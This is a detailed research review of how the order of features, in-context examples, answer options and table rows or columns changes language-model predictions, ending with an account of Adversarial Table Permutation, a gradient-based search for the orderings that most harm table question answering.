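In a real table, the features have meaningful names and somebody has usually chosen their order. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) tested whether shuffling the features of such tables matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on rows from four million tables, which they had filtered from a much larger set gathered from websites and GitHub. The resulting model, TabuLa-8B, can make predictions for an unfamiliar table from a few examples in the prompt.

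The team picked 32 prediction tasks at random from standard benchmarks, shuffled the order of the features in each, and tested the same model on both versions with 0, 8, 16 and 32 examples. Accuracy dropped slightly after the shuffle, but the confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped at every number of examples. The model also remained more accurate than the conventional methods trained on the same few examples.

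The order could have made a difference even though the intervals overlap. The team used at most 128 test records per task, or about 4,100 in all. If each interval covers all 32 tasks together, two accuracies could differ by almost three percentage points and their intervals would still overlap. Comparing the two predictions for each record would have been more sensitive and would also have given a flip rate.

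Gardner and colleagues suggest that the drop is small because people arrange tables carefully. For example, a date often comes first, and a share's highest and lowest prices are side by side, which may make them easier for a model to combine. If they are right, the original order helps the model interpret the record even though it adds no facts about the case.

Memorisation could also explain a drop in accuracy, because a model that saw a public dataset in its original order during pretraining might find the rows harder to recall after a shuffle. The available checks suggest that memorisation plays a small part at most. TabuLa-8B was on average less accurate on tasks that may have been in its fine-tuning data than on other tasks. Grushina and colleagues tested other language models for memorised rows and flagged only 2 of 24 well-known datasets as likely leaks.

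### Reordering only the new record

In the tests so far, the examples in the prompt listed their features in the same order as the new case. In practice, the orders can differ. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on exports from one records system and then switch to another that lists the same features in a different order.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, created such a mismatch by shuffling the features of the test records only. They tested their own method, InsightTab, on the nine public datasets from *TabLLM*. InsightTab first groups similar training records with a decision tree. GPT-4 Turbo then writes plain-language rules for each group, and a cheaper model makes predictions from the rules and 16 examples. They compared InsightTab with a plain prompt and with SumBoost, an earlier method that also uses rules written by a language model.

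With GPT-3.5 Turbo making the predictions, the F1 scores after the shuffle were 64.2 per cent for InsightTab, 36.9 per cent for SumBoost and 31.4 per cent for the plain prompt. These are the scores of three methods, not of one method before and after. The study's main results give a rough idea of how the methods performed without the shuffle:

| Method | F1, original order | F1, test records shuffled |
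|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.8% | 31.4% |
| SumBoost | 53.0% | 36.9% |
| InsightTab | 62.8% | 64.2% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The scores for the original order are averages over training sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 records, while the shuffled test used 128 records. But InsightTab scored 62.6 per cent in the original order with 128 records, almost the same as its average, so the difference in training set size probably doesn't explain drops of 16 and 20 points.

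Yuan and colleagues think the plain prompt did badly because the model relied on the features' positions instead of their meaning. However, if a prompt identifies some values only by their position, shuffling the features changes the facts it states, so a different answer is not an error. Writing the rows as full sentences, as *TabLLM* does, made the predictions more stable.

InsightTab's rules refer to features by name, and most concern a single feature. For example, one rule links a bachelor's degree or higher to an income above $50,000, and a model can apply it wherever the education level appears in the record. SumBoost's rules describe types of people, such as married full-time workers in certain professions, so a model has to gather several features from different places in the record to apply one. This may be why rules helped one method more than the other, although the team did not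 test this explanation separately.

### A model fine-tuned on one layout

The largest effect of feature order appears in work on NCPL, a specialised predictor. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, built it to forecast how well a language model will perform before it is trained. Each record describes one training run with about 14 features, such as model size, amount of data, learning rate and batch size. The target is the run's final loss, which measures how poorly the trained model predicts text.

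NCPL is itself a language model, which Zhang and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 3,225 past runs. A small neural network turns each number into a single input vector, so numbers aren't split into tokens, and a final layer outputs the prediction directly as a number. The model still receives the feature names as text, and the records follow a fixed layout.

In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) gave NCPL the features of 1,905 runs in eight new orders, with each value still attached to its name. NCPL's error rose in every order. Averaged over the eight orders, it was 1.8 to 4.0 times its usual level, depending on which of four groups of runs they tested. In one group it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0337, which made NCPL less accurate than a formula with a handful of fitted constants that it normally beats by a wide margin. The formula's error on the same runs was 0.0285.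 Under the same reorderings, the error of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, stayed between 0.97 and 1.08 times its usual level.

This result can't come from splitting numbers into tokens, writing the answer digit by digit, or choosing tokens at random, because NCPL does none of these. The direction of the change suggests that fine-tuning is the cause. If NCPL were merely unstable, some of the eight orders should have improved its predictions. Instead, the layout used in fine-tuning gave better predictions than all eight, as we would expect if the model had learned where each feature appears.

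A conventional regression would also fail if someone entered the values in a new order, since it might multiply a blood pressure by the coefficient for age. Software prevents this by matching each value to its coefficient by name. NCPL receives the name next to each value, so it has the information to do the same, but fine-tuning on a single layout never required it to use the names.

### Good and bad traits in a job candidate's description

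Feature order can also change how a model judges a person. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch described people with lists of adjectives and found that the first ones had the most influence on participants' impressions. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He created 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad ones.

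In the first test, the model saw both candidates and had to choose one for an interview. In the second, it rated each candidate separately on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of the 200 pairs with each result:

| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the candidate with good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the candidate with bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
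| Rated good traits first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rated bad traits first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Gave both the same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

Claude never chose between the two candidates, answering that they had the same characteristics in a different order. When it rated the candidates one at a time, it could not compare them, and its ratings differed in 22.5 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o's ratings differed in 32.5 per cent and Gemini's in 60.5 per cent. These percentages are in effect pairwise flip rates for a five-point scale.

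Hämäläinen does not report a control that repeats the prompts in the same order, so some of the differences may be variation between runs. But such variation should favour each description about equally often. The least lopsided split was GPT-4o's, with 46 pairs in one direction and 19 in the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand times. Gemini's split was 118 to 3.

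The direction of the effect depended on the question. When GPT-4o chose between candidates, it tended to pick the one whose good traits came first, but when it rated them separately, it more often gave the higher score to the one whose good traits came last. Applicants who wanted to exploit the effect, or employers who wanted to correct for it, would need to know whether the system asks for a choice or for separate ratings.

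People often mention the most important trait first, so a reader may reasonably take the order of a list of adjectives as a hint about emphasis. The order was not meant that way in these prompts, but nothing in them indicated this. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a changed prediction would be for a table row with named features and measured values.

### Why the results differ

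The contrast between NCPL and TabuLa-8B suggests that a model's sensitivity to feature order depends heavily on the layouts used in fine-tuning. Both are fine-tuned language models that read records with named features. NCPL was fine-tuned on records in one layout, and its error multiplied when the layout changed. TabuLa-8B was fine-tuned on a huge variety of tables, which could differ in both their features and the order of those features, and it lost little accuracy. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern. Its error changed by no more than 3.18 per cent in a test that used the same new order for all records, but that test does not show how the model would perform if only the new cases were reordered.

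The two models also differ in size, task and how they handle numbers, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same records, one with the features in a fixed order and the other with the features reshuffled for every record, and then reorder the features in the test cases.

Feature names probably influence the effect of reordering as well. A model can use what it learned about "creatinine" in pretraining, but it has to learn from the examples how "X4" relates to the target. Meaningful names clearly improve accuracy. When Grushina and colleagues replaced placeholders with the real names, AUC without examples rose from 0.625 to 0.682 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.596 to 0.678 for Qwen3-14B. Real names raised TabuLa-8B's accuracy by three to five points in a test with up to 16 examples, but by almost nothing with 32.

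Models plausibly depend less on position when features have meaningful names, which would help explain why Liu and colleagues found clear effects with names like X0 and X1. Their shuffle also broke up a numbered sequence, which may have made the records look odder than a shuffled patient record would. None of these studies varied names and order together, so the explanation remains untested. Meaningful names alone are also not enough to prevent order effects, since NCPL's features have such names.

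Having more features could make a model's predictions more or less sensitive to their order. A random shuffle of n features moves each one by (n² − 1)/(3n) places on average, which is 1.6 places for 5 features, 3.3 for 10 and 6.7 for 20. Longer records therefore give a model more opportunity to mishandle features. But each feature in a long record tends to contribute less to the prediction, so mishandling one does less harm. None of these studies measured order effects on the same task with different numbers of features, so they don't show which tendency is stronger.

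Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. TabuLa-8B's slight drop is in accuracy, which can hide changed predictions, as it did for the four patients. Liu and colleagues predicted a continuous number and compared individual cases, so they could detect much smaller changes. An average can also hide individual changes. In the candidate ratings, GPT-4o gave different ratings under the two orders for about one pair in three, but if those ratings all differed by one point, the average would change by only 0.135 points.

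Finally, the models are old for this field. Most date from 2025 or earlier, and NCPL, from 2026, is a fine-tuned version of a small 2025 model. None of these studies tested feature order on the strongest models available in late 2026, so we can't tell from them how large the effect is in those models. The closest evidence is Paruchuri and colleagues' audit, in which even the most stable model sometimes changed its answer when other parts of the prompt were reordered.

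## What happens when the examples are reordered

The first research on order effects in prompts studied the order of examples. In 2021, two teams reported that reordering a few labelled examples could change a language model's accuracy at classifying text from barely better than chance to almost perfect.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked for the sentiment of new ones. They tried every order of the examples. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering could raise accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent. Labels near the end of the prompt had the most influence. When three positive examples came first and one negative example came last, the model called nearly 90 per cent of the new reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

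A bias like this can leave the ranking of cases unchanged. With one of the team's prompts, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a more than 50 per cent probability of being positive. Raising the threshold to 68 per cent would have brought accuracy to 94 per cent. As with the four patients, the AUC would not have revealed the problem.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for example orders that work well in general and found none. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6 per cent with the next smaller version. The performance of the 24 orders had a correlation of 0.05 between two sizes of GPT-3, so how well an order worked with one size was almost no help in predicting how well it would work with the other.

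Larger models were steadier on only some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of GPT-3's accuracy across runs fell from 10.7 points at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.6 points at 175 billion. On classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the standard deviation rose from 2.9 to 7.3 points. The smaller model was stable on that task because it performed near chance, with 49 per cent accuracy on two equally common classes.

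### Choosing examples and ordering them

Most later work focused on which examples to put in the prompt, assuming that their order mattered less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 15 models and seven datasets. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. They then calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across different orders of the same set, and across different sets in the same order.

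The average standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points when the examples were reordered and 2.25 points, or 14 per cent higher, when they were changed. A standard deviation of 2 points implies a typical gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is far smaller than the swings of 2021, but large enough to change which of two similar models scores higher.

These are the averages for some of the models, in percentage points:

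| Model | Same examples, new order | New examples, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The study's abstract mentions GPT-5, but Li and colleagues tested only its smallest version, GPT-5-nano. Order mattered more than the choice of examples for GPT-5-nano and one other model. They do not report a control that reruns prompts with the same order, so some of GPT-5-nano's variation may come from differences between runs. Those differences would add to the measured effects of both order and example choice, and bring the two closer together.

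The two columns also overlap because replacing the examples changes which ones come first and last in the prompt, so the second column includes some of the effect of position. The comparison can't cleanly divide the variation between the choice of examples and their order, but it does show that order is too important to ignore.

The effect of order is much larger in some cases than on average. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, its accuracy was 33 per cent on average and 64 per cent with the best of 128 orders. As in 2021, good orders did not transfer. The best order for one set of mathematics problems gave 14.5 per cent accuracy on another set, where the average across orders was 14.8 per cent.

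### Reversing the examples in a table

The evidence so far concerns text. For tabular prediction, Liu and colleagues reversed the examples in the same ten-feature task in which they had shuffled the features. GPT-4o-mini's average error changed by these amounts:

| Examples in the prompt | Normal data | Exponential data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.00% | 69.19% |
| 20 | 25.87% | 32.05% |
| 500 | 9.77% | 1.95% |

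On the exponential data, reversing ten examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48. Always predicting the mean would have given an error of 1.59, so the reversal removed 85 per cent of the accuracy the model had gained from the examples.

With ten examples, reordering them changed the error far more than reordering the features, which changed it by 3.46 and 1.37 per cent. With 500 examples, feature order mattered more, changing the error by more than 10 per cent on both kinds of data. This may be because each example makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt, while a new feature order still alters every record. Better learning is a less likely explanation, because on the normal data GPT-4o-mini was no more accurate with 500 examples than with ten.

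Even with 500 examples, reversing their order changed individual predictions significantly more than a rerun did. As with the features, each percentage comes from a single new order.

Llama-3-8B was less sensitive, with changes of 9.68 per cent for ten examples and 3.67 per cent for twenty. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini with another random seed, which changes the order of the training records, changed its error on the normal data by 5.12 per cent, or only 0.006 in absolute terms. Reordering the training records changed a random forest's error by 0.15 per cent, about as much as a new random seed did. TabPFN, which reads the table directly, changed by 0.20 to 1.36 per cent.

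Reordering the examples sometimes has a smaller effect than it did with GPT-4o-mini, even on simple tasks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) tested text classification and linear regression, and reports that the standard deviation of the loss across orders was about 11 per cent of the average loss. The researchers considered this variation minor and left order out of their analysis.

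### Telling the model that the order is arbitrary

An obvious remedy is to explain the situation to the model. Liu and colleagues added a sentence after the examples saying that they were in no particular order. The table shows the average error on the exponential data, with the change from the original prompt in brackets:

| Examples | Original | Reversed | Reversed, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
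| 10 | 0.875 | 1.480 (69.19%) | 1.261 (44.06%) |
| 20 | 0.772 | 1.019 (32.05%) | 0.890 (15.33%) |
| 500 | 0.783 | 0.798 (1.95%) | 0.828 (5.71%) |

The sentence helped with 10 and 20 examples, but large errors remained. With 500 examples the error was higher than without it.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the original prompt did not contain the added sentence. The last column therefore combines the effect of the sentence with that of the order, and the sentence might have raised the error with 500 examples in any order. To find out whether the sentence makes a model less sensitive to order, researchers would have to add it to both prompts and compare the results. The existing results do show that the sentence does not restore the original accuracy.

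### Newer models and a five-point scale

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in June 2026 on ordinal classification, which means choosing from ranked categories. The models graded sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The prompt included 25 examples, five for each grade.

The team used four orders of the examples: the original one, a random one, and two sorted by grade, upwards and downwards. In a separate test they moved some or all of the examples behind the sentence that the model had to grade. Here are the any-flip rates for six of the models, based on 200 sentences:

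| Model | Order of the examples | Placement of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 39.4% |

Even the most consistent model changed its grade for one sentence in ten when the examples were moved. Placement affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most, lowering its accuracy by 26 points when all the examples came after the sentence being graded.

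The rates for example order probably overstate its effect. Wang and colleagues ran this test at temperature 0 and attributed every change to the new order because they assumed the output would otherwise be identical. But in Paruchuri and colleagues' audit, rerunning unchanged prompts changed 3 to 11 per cent of Gemini-Pro 3.1's answers. That variation could explain much of Gemini's 10 per cent rate in Wang and colleagues' test, but it could hardly explain Llama's 33 per cent.

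The team ran a same-order control at a temperature of 0.7, but only to check a different change, reversing the numbers assigned to the grades. In six of the ten models, the reversal changed significantly more answers than a rerun did. In the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### Finding the majority among 2,000 texts

The largest gaps come from a task with no labelled examples. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (October 2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave 15 models a list of 2,000 short texts, such as film reviews or sentences about Java. Each text belonged to one of two classes, and the model had to identify which class was more common. The more common class always had 1,100 texts and the other 900.

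The team kept only texts that two language models had classified correctly one at a time, so each text was easy by itself. They then arranged the same 2,000 texts in seven patterns. For example, the majority class could come first, last or in the middle, or the whole list could be shuffled.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap of the 15 models between its best and worst pattern, at 40 points, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. The gap was 90 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 91 for Gemma 4 26B. In about nine runs out of ten, two of the models ran out of space before answering, so their gaps are based on very few answers.

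Chance widens these gaps somewhat. Most patterns had 30 runs per model, and a model that was wrong at random in a fifth of its runs, whatever the pattern, would still show a gap of nearly 20 points between the best and worst of seven patterns. But the models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle. Chance would not produce that consistency across models.

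Classifying 2,000 texts and keeping count is much harder than scoring one record. The limit of 20,000 output tokens leaves ten tokens per text, and the model can't skip any large part of the list without risking a wrong answer. A model that read only the first 200 texts would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came last, a gap of 100 points. When a model scores one patient, by contrast, the patient's own record determines the answer. The labelled examples only show how to use that record, so overlooking a few need not change the prediction.

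Many models seemed to take such a shortcut. Chen and colleagues read 222 chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72 per cent of them, the model mainly went through texts from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. Of all the runs with available reasoning, whether correct or not, only 30 mentioned every text by number, and 29 of those gave the correct answer.

This pattern suggests that much of the order effect comes from incomplete processing, although a written chain of reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Prompts that stressed considering every text, or suggested counting in groups, did not consistently help the three models tested. The order effect still appeared with lists of 100 texts, and it tended to grow as the lists became longer and the classes more evenly balanced.

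### Clear questions with rotated options

Compare this with a test in which order made almost no difference. In *Maya a1* (November 2026), Khan and L asked Gemma 4 31B multiple-choice questions about the sentiment of a text, the type of a hardware fault or the content of a support ticket. They rotated the answer options until each had occupied every position:

| Questions | Options | Number of questions | Any-flip rate | Average accuracy |
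|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 3 | 58 | 0.0% | 96.6% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 106 | 0.9% | 99.4% |
| Hardware faults | 5 | 82 | 2.4% | 96.6% |

In total, the answer changed for three of 246 questions. With so few questions, the true rates of change could be higher, up to about 5 per cent for the support tickets.

The questions were also unusually clear because ambiguous ones were discarded, which a hospital can't do with its patients. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each question to fit a given answer and then answered it without seeing that answer. Khan and L kept a question only if the two answers matched, which removed 36 per cent of the support tickets and 18 per cent of the hardware faults.

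The test with 2,000 texts also included Gemma 4 31B, whose accuracy differed by 51 points between the best and worst patterns. A likely explanation for the contrast is that one task required a single judgement and the other required the model to combine 2,000 of them. The difficulty of individual items doesn't explain it, because both teams had filtered out difficult ones.

### Fragile and stable settings

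Predictions change most often when the model is unsure. Khan and L mainly study Laya, the small model that often switched categories in the earlier test of reordered lists. Laya changed its answer on 25.8 per cent of 951 questions. The rate was 54 per cent for the third of questions where it was least confident and 8 per cent for the third where it was most confident. Its accuracy was 42 per cent on questions where the answer changed and 79 per cent on the rest. Part of that difference is automatic, since an answer that changes can't be right every time.

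Reducing the number of grades has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues merged the five grades into three, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose by 25 points. The share of answers that differed between a random and a sorted order of the examples fell by 26 to 32 points. The improvements were larger with two grades, but the team also removed all neutral sentences, which made the test easier.

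However, a more accurate model is not always more stable. The version of Qwen3-8B without instruction training was 7 points more accurate than the standard version, but its share of changed answers was 12 points higher when the examples were sorted from positive to negative instead of randomly ordered.

The effect of adding examples depends on the task. In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that more examples did not reliably reduce the variation. Later models accept far longer prompts, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that they were less sensitive to random shuffling when the prompt contained many examples. The tabular results with 500 examples are consistent with this finding.

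In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), Chung, Liu and colleagues confirmed this for simple classification, but found the opposite for mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested five random orders of up to 128 examples, and in the mathematics tasks the standard deviation of accuracy grew as they added examples. They suggest that the model uses worked solutions like a course of lessons, in which order matters, while in simple classification it uses the examples mainly to find similar cases. Reordering past patients in a prompt may therefore have a different effect when the prompt includes a doctor's reasoning for each one than when it gives only the outcomes.

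Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping examples with the same label lowers performance. This may explain an apparent contradiction in the results of Wang and colleagues, where reducing the examples from five per grade to one made Qwen3-8B more stable. Sorting by grade creates blocks of examples with the same label when there are five per grade, but not when there is only one. A table exported from a hospital database could easily contain such blocks, for instance if it lists all readmitted patients before the others.

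Tabular prediction from examples in the prompt is probably one of the fragile settings, at least for records with many features. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables of labelled examples and asked it to classify new rows. They varied the number of features using random projections, which made each new feature a mixture of the original ones. As the number of features grew, eight conventional methods held steady or improved, while the language model became less accurate. With about 16 or more features, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common class.

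The study shows that a strong model can have difficulty combining many values across many examples, which a prompt full of past patients also requires. However, the study did not reorder anything, and its mixed features had no medical or everyday meaning that could have helped the model. If a model fails completely and always gives the same class, reordering would not change its predictions, but they would be useless. The risk from reordering is greatest in cases of intermediate difficulty, where the model has learned something from the examples but remains unsure.

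## Searching for the most harmful order

Most of the tests so far used a few random orders or a simple change such as a reversal, so they were unlikely to include the most harmful order. A table with eight rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 × 10^9, arrangements, and adding one row and one column raises the number to 1.3 × 10^11. If one arrangement in a thousand leads a model to a wrong answer, the smaller table has 1.6 million harmful arrangements, but 20 random shuffles have only a 2 per cent chance of including one. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3,000 shuffles.

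In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues search directly for harmful arrangements with a method called Adversarial Table Permutation (ATP). They apply it to table question answering, in which a model receives a whole table as text and answers a question about it. The table's columns are its features and its rows are its records.

### How the search works

ATP needs a number that rises as the model does worse. It uses the cross-entropy loss of the correct answer,

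L = −Σ log P(aₜ | reordered table, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. If the model gives the answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is −log(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.33. If another order lowers them to 0.5 and 0.2, the loss rises to 2.30.

An order can't change by a small amount, so we can't directly use the usual way to maximise a loss, which is to follow its gradient. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input number. An order can be written as a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in every row and column. Multiplying the table T by one such matrix on each side, as in P_r T P_c, reorders its rows and columns, though ATP always leaves the header row at the top.

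ATP therefore searches a larger, continuous set, the doubly stochastic matrices. Their entries are numbers from 0 to 1, and every row and column adds up to 1. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that these matrices are exactly the weighted averages of permutation matrices, so each one is a blend of orders. A language model can process such a blend because it converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and embeddings can be averaged.

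To stay within this set, ATP uses Sinkhorn normalisation. It starts with a grid of unrestricted numbers, takes their exponentials to make them positive, and then divides the rows and the columns by their sums in turn. Here is an invented example for two columns, starting from the values 1.1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 0 in the second:

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 3.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
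| Divide rows by their sums | 0.750, 0.250 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Divide columns by their sums | 0.600, 0.333 | 0.400, 0.667 |
| Divide rows again | 0.643, 0.357 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| After many rounds | 0.634, 0.366 | 0.366, 0.634 |

The result blends 63 per cent of the current order with 37 per cent of the swapped one. Every step is smooth, so the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the four starting values.

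A table whose first column is 63 per cent age and 37 per cent creatinine does not exist, however, and a blend might confuse a model in ways that no real order would. To discourage blends, ATP subtracts a penalty based on entropy,

H(D) = −Σ D_ij log D_ij,

which is zero for a true order and largest for an even mixture. The matrix above has an entropy of 1.31, close to the maximum of 1.39 for two columns. With 0.99 in place of 0.634, it would be 0.11. The full objective is the loss minus ten times the entropy of the row matrix and ten times that of the column matrix.

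An alternative is to divide the starting values by a small "temperature" before taking exponentials. Dong and colleagues found that this method needed a temperature of 0.05 or less, which made the calculation unstable. In the example, it would require computing e^22, about 3.6 billion, but the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold is 65,504.

The last step turns the blend back into a real order. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching problems, picks the permutation with the largest total weight. In the example, keeping the order gives 0.634 + 0.634 = 1.27 and swapping the columns gives 0.73, so the order stays the same. ATP also does this rounding during the search to set the tokens' position numbers, which can't be blended.

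The search takes 20 rounds, or about ten seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor. It is not guaranteed to find the worst order, so the worst order does at least as much damage as the results show.

With short lists, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by trying every order. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) did so for prompts with two to six examples, which have at most 720 orders. For Llama-3-8B, the worst order at least halved the average score in more than 50 per cent of cases on one task and 80 per cent on another. A small network they trained to propose harmful orders came close to these rates without trying every order. They scored answers by word overlap, so some of the falls may reflect different wording rather than worse answers. No one has checked ATP this way, although an average table in one of its datasets has four columns and therefore only 24 column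 orders.

### The questions and the judge

The tests of ATP use three public datasets. The best known is WTQ, which Pasupat and Liang (2015) introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. It has 22,033 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia tables, such as "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" TATQA covers financial reports, and many of its questions need arithmetic. The answers in FeTaQA are free-form sentences.

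To exclude questions that depend on the table's order, Dong and colleagues searched for words such as "first", "last" and "top", checked the matches by hand, and removed 3.0 per cent of the WTQ questions, 0.6 per cent of FeTaQA and none of TATQA. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) dropped every question containing any of 13 such words, which removed about 10 per cent of WTQ and 3 per cent of TATQA. That is probably too many, since some of these questions, such as the one about Greece, can be answered from the year column whatever the table's order. But Dong and colleagues may have removed too few from WTQ, since 5.5 per cent of the 200 WTQ questions that Pasupat and Liang classified by hand required knowing which row comes next.

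But a few overlooked questions whose answers depend on the order can't explain the results. If there were another 5 per cent of these and the model failed all of them after a shuffle, the average score would fall by at most 0.05.

Gemini-2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer. Its input included the question and both answers but not the table, so the table's order could not affect the scores directly. The scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings on 500 answers.

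### Random shuffles and the search

The team tested ten open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average scores of the two strongest:

| Dataset | Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| WTQ | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TATQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
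| TATQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FeTaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| FeTaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

(The paper's running text gives a fall from 0.50 to 0.41 for Llama on TATQA, but those are its FeTaQA scores.)

ATP did more damage than any other method tested, but a single random shuffle accounts for 47 to 74 per cent of the total fall in these six rows. ATP lowered the score only 0.04 to 0.07 further than the worst of 20 random shuffles. It also works without the correct answers, by looking for an order that changes the model's output as much as possible. That version lowered Llama's score on WTQ to 0.26, compared with 0.22 when the search used the answers.

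Llama's score on WTQ fell by 0.15 with the first shuffle and by just 0.02 more with the worst of 20, which the team chose separately for each question. The second drop is surprisingly small. If a model answered a question correctly in 95 per cent of orders, independently each time, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of answering correctly in all 20. The result suggests that the original order was unusually good and that most random orders were about equally bad for a given question. This fits Gardner and colleagues' suggestion that people arrange tables in ways that help a model interpret them.

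Memorisation is a weaker explanation. In *Exploring the Robustness of Language Models for Tabular Question Answering*, Bhandari, Xing and colleagues (2024) asked models the questions without the tables. The larger models answered 6 per cent of WTQ questions correctly but only 1 per cent of TATQA questions, even though shuffling reduced accuracy more on TATQA.

### Columns and rows

The team also ran ATP on the rows alone and on the columns alone. Across the ten models and three datasets, reordering the columns did more harm in 25 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other five, even though there were far fewer column orders to choose from. An average WTQ table, with ten rows and five columns, has 3.6 million row orders but only 120 column orders.

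One possible reason is that the prompt lists the table row by row, so moving a column changes the text of every row, while moving a row leaves the text within it unchanged. Predictions about patients would then be more sensitive to the order of the features than to the order of the rows.

Other tests mostly had similar results. In *MMTU*, Xing, He and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tables in a benchmark of 25 tasks and tested four models, including GPT-5. Scores fell more when they shuffled columns than when they shuffled rows, even though they always left the first three columns in place. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on WTQ questions with an answer in a single cell, accuracy fell by 7.3 points with shuffled columns and 0.6 points with shuffled rows.

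Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite, that reordering rows lowered accuracy more than reordering columns. Their larger models answered 36 per cent of WTQ questions correctly with the original tables, 35 per cent with the columns reordered and 30 per cent with the rows reordered. Part of the gap could be due to questions whose answers depend on the table's order, which in WTQ mostly concern rows. Bhandari and colleagues do not report removing them. *RoTA* (2026) reports a smaller difference in the same direction for TAMO, a system that gives a language model a separate encoding of the table's structure. TAMO's accuracy fell from 59.9 per cent to 54.8 per cent when the rows were reordered and to 56.2 per cent when the columns were.

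Reordering columns may also have done more harm than reordering rows in ATP's results because it changed the facts in some tables. For Llama, harmful column orders lowered the score by 0.15 more than harmful row orders on TATQA, but by only 0.04 more on WTQ. Financial tables often have headings that span several columns, such as "three months ended" above two different years. If the text version puts such a heading over only one of its columns, a shuffle separates it from the others. Pasupat and Liang avoided this in WTQ by copying the content of a merged cell into every cell it covered. Dong and colleagues screened the questions for order dependence, but did not report a similar check of the tables.

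Row order and column order can also interact, so testing them separately can miss most of the effect. On FeTaQA, the worst row order that ATP found lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.02 and the worst column order lowered it by 0.05, but changing both lowered it by 0.19.

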